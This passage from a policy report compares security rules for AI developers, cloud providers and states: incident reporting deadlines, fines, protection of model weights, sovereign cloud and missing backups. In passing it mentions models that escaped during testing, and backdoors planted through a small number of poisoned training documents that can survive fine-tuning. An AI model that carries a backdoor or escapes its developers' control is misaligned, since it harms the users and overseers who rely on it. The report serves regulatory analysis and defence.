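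The escapes also raised the question of when the Act begins to apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. A court may reject this reading. It also covers theft poorly, since secretly copying an unreleased model has no obvious effect on the market.

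### Cloud and data-centre operators

The AI Act contains little about companies that only rent out computing power. Their main duties in the EU come from NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of important services. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for not fully doing so.

NIS2 covers cloud and data-centre providers but generally exempts those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. The others must assess their risks, prepare for incidents, keep backups, control access and check the security of their suppliers. Directors must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. National authorities can inspect large providers at any time, but they normally inspect medium-sized ones only after signs of a problem. Member states must set the maximum fine for a large provider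 at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

After a significant incident, the provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month of that notification. A 2024 Commission regulation defines "significant" for these industries. For a data centre, significant incidents include a compromise of physical access, which would cover a technician attaching a recording device to a memory slot, as in the TEE.fail attack. For a cloud service, they include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes.

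NIS2 defines cloud services broadly, so an AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet may be covered, even though the directive does not list AI developers as a category.

Britain is moving the same way with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself. Large AI data centres are far above both thresholds. The bill sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents as NIS2.

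### Intrusion and content in Chinese law

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "network operators", a term broad enough to include AI developers, cloud companies and most businesses with an online service. A new article on AI commits the state to support algorithms, training data and computing power, and to monitor risks more closely. It also encourages the use of AI for cybersecurity but places no specific duty on developers, so those who train models in China mostly have the same security duties as other network operators.

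Chinese law uses the word *anquan* for both safety and security, and the same texts often regulate both intrusions and political content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* in 2026. The table separates the rules on intrusions from those on political content in this law and in two national standards that took effect in November 2025.

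| Text | Protection against intrusion, theft or tampering | Control of content |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Block intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, back up important data, encrypt | Stop banned information from spreading, delete it and report it |
| Standard on training data (GB/T 45652) | Encrypt data in transit, keep backups, label each training batch so that its contents are traceable | Reject any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy" information, and filter all the rest |
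| Standard on generative AI services (GB/T 45654) | Check regularly for backdoors, audit the code, separate the training systems from the live service | At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must avoid 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state |

China's State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) requires developers to filter all training data for banned content, but only recommends filtering out poisoned data. Its assessment method lists the poisoning check as optional, so a developer could pass without checking for poisoned data but would fail if its data contained too much banned content.

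The assessment for banned content would also be a poor test for poisoned data. Inspectors read at least 4,000 random items and accept the data if at least 96 per cent are free of the listed risks, so a sample of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 bad items. A percentage is a reasonable measure of how much propaganda or pornography a dataset contains, but the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor are a tiny share of a large dataset, and a sample of 4,000 would probably miss them all.

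Developers must record the web address of any page they collect, which can help trace both banned articles and poisoned pages. ETSI's standard only recommends keeping this record.

The standards are formally voluntary, as the "T" in their numbers indicates. But GB/T 45654 also supports the process for registering public chatbots with the authorities, so a company that ignores it may have trouble launching a product. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) casts doubt on whether the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Some of the advice is also technically weak. For example, the standard suggests fine-tuning a model to deal with a backdoor, but experiments have found that backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

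The main changes to China's cybersecurity law in 2026 were to the penalties. Under the old law, an ordinary operator that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,300), according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum is now 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the failure has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. Operators of critical infrastructure face fines of up to 10 million yuan. AI is not among the sectors the law names as critical, but the list is open-ended, and computers that run AI for a bank or power grid could qualify.

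Separate rules give critical infrastructure operators one hour to report a serious incident and other network operators four hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). State bodies have two hours, and any operator that suspects a crime must also tell the police (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown reads the rules as covering only incidents rated "relatively major" or worse, while Latham & Watkins argues in *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* that the deadlines apply to incidents of any severity. A cautious company would report every incident, which would probably give the authorities more reports than they can use.

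### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by outsiders and staff. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA.

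The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak security if it promised nothing stronger. Publication still has some effect, because customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. The developer may remove details that would endanger its security if it explains what kind of information it removed and why. This is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help a thief, but readers may be unable to tell whether the company is closer to SL2 or SL4.

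SB 53 does not provide for inspections of developers' defences, but it protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a violation. A security engineer in such a role who finds that the company is not following its published framework can therefore tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million for each.

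The reporting duty is narrower still. The law counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so developers do not have to report theft alone. When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

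In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI assessments and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York and Illinois also have laws that cover the most advanced models and include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who inspects, and what a violation costs

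| Rules | Main organisations covered | Who enforces them | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies; the Office has sent questions |
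| NIS2 | Medium and large cloud and data-centre providers | National cybersecurity authorities | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for large providers | Applies through national laws |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Cyberspace, police and telecoms departments | 10 million yuan; probably 2 million outside critical infrastructure | Applies, with higher fines since January |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, for most duties | The attorney general | $1 million per violation | Applies |

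The 2 million yuan estimate comes from Latham & Watkins, which notes that the amended law's example of the worst consequences concerns critical infrastructure.

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million for breaching Article 55, whereas SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for a leading one. A leading company is more likely to worry about the publicity from a lawsuit under SB 53 than about the fine.

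### A theft in two jurisdictions

Suppose a San Francisco developer trains a model in California and rents servers in Frankfurt to serve European customers. The model went on sale in the EU in early 2026, and the developer has signed the code of practice. The cloud provider has its main EU office in Germany, and both companies are large. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, they discover that somebody has copied the weights from the Frankfurt servers.

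| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Rule | Does the theft alone require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Germany's cybersecurity authority | Warning by Tuesday 8 December, notification by Thursday 10 December, final report a month later | NIS2, through German law | Yes, if the thief broke into the provider's own systems |
| Developer | A data protection authority | Thursday 10 December | The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR | Only if the thief also took personal data, such as customers' conversations |
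| Developer | The AI Office | Saturday 12 December | The AI Act's code of practice | Yes |
| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 22 December | SB 53 | Only if somebody dies or is injured |

The provider's duty to report in the first row depends on how the thief got in. If the thief exploited a flaw in the software that separates customers, the provider has suffered an incident and must report it. If the thief used one of the developer's own passwords, the provider's systems worked as designed, and it can argue that it has nothing to report. The two companies may not know by Tuesday morning which happened, so the provider should send the early warning anyway and correct it later.

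The code sets the five-day deadline for telling the AI Office and lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that had not signed the code would be bound only by the Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause to people, property, fundamental rights, the environment or critical infrastructure. The developer could claim that a quiet theft had not yet caused such harm, although losing such a valuable asset looks like serious harm to property. If the stolen model was unreleased, the developer could also argue that the Act did not yet apply.

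In Shanghai the first deadline would be 13:00 on the same Monday. The theft would probably have to be reported even if the rules exclude minor incidents. Allcom's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Demands Faster Incident Reporting From Companies* puts the threshold for financial losses at 5 million yuan (about $735,000), and a leading model costs far more than that to train. One report would go to the provincial office of China's internet regulator and another to the police.

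The developer's home state would hear of the theft last, if at all. Under other American rules, a publicly traded company may have to tell investors about a theft that matters to its finances. But a rich developer might decide that losing an older model was not financially material, even if criminals could do serious harm with it. It would also be sensible for the developer to call the FBI, which can investigate across borders.

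### Whether binding duties improve security

The main argument for binding rules is that they stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. This argument is strongest where a breach mostly harms people outside the company. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 turned leading developers' voluntary practices into law to create a "level playing field". It levels the field only in part, because each developer still writes its own promises. The code of practice does better, since it at least lists what to protect and from whom.

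Reporting laws can also help other potential victims if an agency analyses the reports quickly and passes on warnings. The AI Office has had difficulty assembling an overall picture, which suggests that receiving reports is easier than analysing them.

The best evidence on disclosure duties comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by a modest 6.1 per cent on average. Some of that reduction may have come from victims who cancelled their cards after receiving a letter. AI developers cannot cancel stolen model weights, so the benefit of disclosure would have to come from companies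 taking more care and from warnings to others.

Experience with the GDPR, which introduced a 72-hour deadline in 2018, shows that short deadlines can produce unnecessary reports. That September, Britain's data protection regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that their breach did not need reporting. Some of this was probably because the rule was new. China's four-hour deadline could have a similar effect, because a company can learn very little about an incident in that time.

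Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that does not monitor its outgoing traffic may never discover that somebody copied its weights, so it would have nothing to report. A reporting duty without a monitoring duty therefore favours companies that do not monitor. NIS2 and the Chinese law both require operators to monitor their systems. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not to monitor for theft.

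The main argument against such duties is their cost to small firms. When the Commission proposed NIS2, it estimated that newly covered companies would have to spend up to 22 per cent more on computer security in the first years. It expected savings from fewer and less costly incidents to outweigh this increase, but those savings are harder to measure than the spending. The EU has since acted on complaints about the burden of its rules, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus as an attempt to simplify the AI Act.

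The duties on model developers hardly affect small firms directly. The company with the bird app trains far below either computing threshold, its product is not high-risk, and with fewer than 50 staff it would normally be outside NIS2. The rules would mainly affect it through its customers. A large cloud company that has to check its suppliers may send it a long questionnaire, and other customers may send different ones. A common form or a recognised certificate would save the company time without weakening the customers' checks.

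The thresholds create a different problem because they depend on the size of the company or model rather than the damage a failure could do. A credential stolen from the small company that made LiteLLM exposed organisations around the world, but neither SB 53 nor Article 55 would have covered the company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product-security law, could cover small companies that sell widely used tools, though it treats some free software more leniently. Its reporting duties, which were due to start in September 2026, give software makers 24 hours to warn the authorities about severe incidents.

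The objection that these laws produce paperwork instead of security is strongest where a law requires only documents. A developer can publish an impressive framework under SB 53 and spend little on the controls it describes, and the state would probably learn of this only from an employee. Inspections and tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone, but they require skilled staff, whom governments struggle to hire. Because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, testing those companies thoroughly would be more practical for a regulator than reading documents from thousands of smaller ones.

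On 18 November, California's governor proposed state security and safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and wider incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state legislature would have to pass most of these into law. A much smaller amendment to SB 53 would require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody has died or been injured. This would place almost no burden on the few companies affected, because the report can be short and SB 53 already exempts such reports from public release.

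## Countries that rely on foreign clouds, chips and models

Governments can enforce fines and reporting deadlines only against companies within their legal reach. Most governments have no leading AI developer or large cloud company at home, so they rent foreign computers, run foreign models on them and buy foreign chips for any machines of their own. Some are now paying for sovereign compute, which is computing capacity for AI that a state controls by ownership, location or law. This can put the data beyond the reach of foreign courts, but the state still depends on the companies that make the chips.

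### Risks a state can and cannot control

Suppose a health ministry in a small country rents GPUs from an American cloud provider to run a model that reads X-rays.

| Risk | Who mainly controls it | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff passwords | The ministry | Run its own login system with physical security keys |
| Loss or exposure of stored scans | The ministry | Choose where copies sit, keep one offline and hold the encryption keys |
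| Careless local contractors | The ministry | Limit their permissions and write security duties into contracts |
| Slow response to an intrusion | The ministry | Keep its own logs and a team that can cut access at any hour |
| Flaws in chip firmware | The chip maker | Install updates and check attestations |
| Dishonest staff at the provider | The provider | Use confidential computing, which fails against someone who can open the server |
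| A foreign legal order for data | A foreign state | Keep the decryption keys where the provider cannot hand them over |
| A cut-off of service | The provider and its government | Keep another model ready to run locally |

The first four rows cover the weaknesses behind most of this year's intrusions, so a ministry with the necessary staff can remove much of its risk without owning a data centre.

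A cut-off is harder to prepare for. When a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, customers got no transition period, and good behaviour would not have helped them, as the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal points out in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). Models with downloadable weights offer some protection, since being a few months behind the leading models would hardly matter for reading X-rays, but the ministry would still need chips to run them.

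Even chips that a government owns and houses itself may one day be open to a foreign cut-off. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the sponsor of a US bill on chip security envisages chips that need a time-limited licence, which the US government could renew or revoke through the hardware itself. The bill's current text does not require such licences. If it did, buyers would have to worry that hackers, as well as the US government, could disable their chips.

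### The EU's four levels of sovereign cloud

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty requirements for cloud services used by the public sector. Three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

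The proposal has four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, sets out the requirements for each level.

| Level | Who checks | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider guarantees that it need not report unexploited flaws to a foreign government |
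| 2 | An independent auditor | Staff and equipment in the EU; protection against foreign access and foreign sanctions; a full software bill of materials |
| 3 | An independent auditor | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries |
| 4 | An independent auditor | EU ownership and control without exception; effective control over all software components |

Nearly every provider that sells to the public sector would need level 1. Governments would then assess which activities need a higher level. The rule on unexploited flaws is good because unpatched flaws are valuable to spies.

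A country qualifies for the level 3 exception only if it has no measures that could compel a provider to degrade or disrupt its service. The United States would struggle to meet that condition after June, although the company it ordered to cut off users was a model developer, not a cloud provider. An American provider might still reach level 2, but it would have to show that American trade controls could not interrupt its European service, which is hard for a subsidiary to promise.

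Foreign courts can still order European-owned providers to hand over data. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French provider OVHcloud, which has a Canadian business, to hand over customer data. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* cites the case as evidence that sovereign status protects less than people assume. The proposed act partly addresses this by requiring European providers, from level 2 upward, to separate themselves legally and technically from any subsidiary outside the EU, though a court elsewhere may not respect the separation.

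The proposal is much weaker on chips. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). If "all software components" at level 4 includes the firmware on an Nvidia GPU, no provider of AI computing could qualify today. If the requirement excludes firmware, the most sensitive European workloads could run on code that no European can inspect.

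The same is true of the EU's AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. In July 2026 the Commission opened a call for the Gigafactories that is meant to mobilise €20 billion. A European owner could keep such a site running through a dispute with an American cloud company, but could not expand it or replace broken chips during an American export ban.

None of this is law yet. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November, which is not Parliament's final position. The negotiators worry about "label shopping", in which providers seek recognition in the most lenient country, and want common EU standards and accredited auditors. They would also require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess whether they need levels 2 to 4. techUK's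 *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that this would apply only to a company's critical activities, so a power company could run its grid controls on a sovereign cloud and leave its payroll where it is.

The argument over cost centres on that extension. The think tank ECIPE estimates that the act will cost €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for ECIPE's study. About 69 per cent of ECIPE's total is for moving applications and rewriting software, a real expense that governments tend to forget.

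ECIPE's €115 billion cost estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that ECIPE assumed a fifth of the affected work would need level 3 or 4 and that the rules would reach a quarter of private cloud use in critical sectors. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from €35.6 billion to €233 billion. ECIPE put no value on better security or on protection from a cut-off, so the study doesn't show whether the act is worth its cost. The possible cost is still a good reason to reserve levels 3 and 4 for services whose loss would be an emergency.

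### Gulf campuses built with American chips

The United Arab Emirates has tied itself to American suppliers. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads construction of a data centre campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

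American officials first controlled the chips through export licences. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That many chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the campus's first phase.

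Alvarez & Marsal describes such conditions using the examples of the Saudi university KAUST and of G42. The operator screens each user and approves each project separately. It tracks chips by serial number from purchase to disposal, restricts the export of trained weights and monitors what users run. At KAUST, a consultant approved by the Commerce Department checks compliance. These measures are mainly meant to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, but most would also make theft harder.

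They take a lot of time and skilled staff. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large new programme needs to spend 12 to 36 months and a single-digit percentage of its total cost on them, and that skilled staff are the tightest constraint. The firm discloses that it is KAUST's consultant and that its team helped design G42's secure environment while at another company, so it has an interest in more such work. The proposed EU act has a sensible rule for such conflicts, which bars auditors who sold the provider related services in the previous year.

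In July 2026 the United States began allowing approved buyers in the UAE to receive advanced chips without a licence. These buyers are UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American AI companies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). G42 and Core42 must become American companies by early April 2027 or apply again, but the rule does not define what becoming American involves (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026). Saudi Arabia still relies on licences, which the United States can revoke.

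When Washington dropped the licences, it also dropped the conditions attached to them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy huge numbers of chips without the earlier security conditions, that limits on remote use from China no longer apply, and that model weights in the Gulf may be harder to protect because American officials can see and do less there. Some general restrictions on who may use the chips, and for what, still apply. G42 has announced its own framework, with staff screening, continuous monitoring and verified chip locations, but describes much of it as planned. Protections that Washington could enforce through a licence now depend more on the company's promises.

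The UAE also has to defend its buildings. Six people told Reuters that after the Iranian strikes of March 2026, officials began planning to spread the campus over several sites, put some of it underground and add air defences. Iran has published a video naming the first phase as a target. Every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting up the chips can slow large training runs, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026). The first 200 megawatts were due this year, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had got.

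### Indonesia's missing backups

Few countries can pay for either course. Indonesia is a middle-income country, far poorer per person than the UAE or most of the EU, and it relies on foreign chips and foreign investment in cloud services. Microsoft alone pledged $1.7 billion in 2024 for cloud and AI there. Indonesia's AI strategy, published in 2020, looks to 2045 and makes infrastructure and data one of its four focus areas. The country also had a national cybersecurity agency, BSSN, and an incident-response team for government.

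In June 2024 ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, hit a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia. It disrupted more than 200 public bodies and delayed passengers at airport immigration desks. The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom. The head of BSSN, the national cybersecurity agency, then told parliament that 98 per cent of the data at the site had no backup. The communications minister said agencies could have chosen backup but had gone without it because of tight budgets.

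The attackers later released the decryption key for free, though governments can't count on that. Indonesia had a strategy, an agency and a response team, but nobody had made sure that each ministry had money to back up its files. A health ministry that wants to train a model on ten years of scans needs to back up those scans before it buys GPUs.

Staffing is the other gap. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two on duty takes at least ten. A large cloud provider spreads that cost over thousands of customers. A small state has to find ten people who could probably earn more at a bank or abroad, and it needs them whether it has one national data centre or twenty.

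Readers of a poorer country's AI strategy can ask how many people answer alerts on a Sunday, who has the authority to disconnect a ministry, and which budget line pays for backups. A promise of "secure and trusted AI" gives little assurance if these questions have no answers.

### Whether data is safer at home

Data localisation rules require organisations to keep certain data inside the country. Supporters want to keep records under local law and out of reach of foreign pressure. Storing data locally achieves this only partly, because American law lets investigators demand data that American companies store abroad. If an American provider can satisfy the rule by building a local data centre, the rule protects against much less than many supporters think.

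Storing all data within the country can also make it easier to lose. A battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside copy. South Korea is rich and technically advanced, so poverty only partly explains missing backups. Governments also seem to neglect them because skipping them has no immediate consequences.

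Ukraine's parliament, by contrast, changed the law a week before the Russian invasion of 2022 to let government data leave the country, and officials then moved it to foreign clouds. Microsoft reported that Russian missiles struck a government data centre early in the war. A strict localisation rule would have kept the data in Ukraine, exposed to such strikes.

Large foreign clouds have also suffered breaches and lost data. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. One theft exposed them all because they shared a provider, and an official American review called the breach preventable. In September, Amazon said that it could not restore data held in only one of its damaged UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain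 because the site helped American military intelligence, so a ministry that rents from such a provider may be exposed to attacks by the provider's enemies.

These cases don't show how often national and foreign clouds lose government data, and nobody has published comparable figures. The claim that big providers are safer therefore rests mostly on the argument about staff costs. That argument is a good one for ordinary criminal attacks, the kind most ministries face. It doesn't apply to a foreign court order or a cut-off, because a provider's skill doesn't help there.

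A government can combine the benefits of foreign and domestic hosting without building its own cloud. It can run its services on a large foreign provider's cloud, keep control of the encryption keys and login system, and store one encrypted copy of its data at home and another in a friendly country. The home copy protects against losing access to the provider, and the foreign copy protects against fire, missiles and ransomware. A few services, such as a population register or emergency care records, also need a simple local version that works with no outside connection. Data localisation rules should allow encrypted copies abroad, because they are the best protection against losing the data.

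### Shared data centres and shared defenders

Estonia has kept such copies of its core government databases since 2019, in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. This arrangement is known as a digital embassy. Gulf states are interested, but none has one yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says that it is a lot to ask a country to host sensitive work that it cannot see. Databases are also much easier to move than AI services, which would need spare GPUs in the host country.

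States can also buy cloud and AI services together. The proposed EU act includes a joint purchasing scheme, and participating authorities would fund it with a fee of about 2 per cent of their spending. The act would also create a EuroCloud Federation, a shared platform that public bodies could join under common rules. Joint purchasing would probably help small countries most. ECIPE found that providers able to meet the top two levels are mostly in France and Germany, so a small state buying alone might pay more.

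Training may be the cheapest form of help for poorer countries. In 2018 Singapore committed S$30 million over five years to a centre that trains officials and incident responders from across Southeast Asia, and the region's governments have since set up a joint computer emergency response team. Courses alone will not fix the shortage of skilled staff if graduates leave for better-paid jobs, so donors that fund training could also top up the salaries of those who stay.

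Sharing a security desk staffed around the clock would go further. If ten small states ran one desk with two analysts always on duty, each would need to supply about one person instead of the ten needed to run its own. The desk could watch for known malicious packages, pass on warnings and call the right official at any hour. Each state would still need its own official with the authority to disconnect a system, and the governments would have to agree beforehand on which logs the desk may read.
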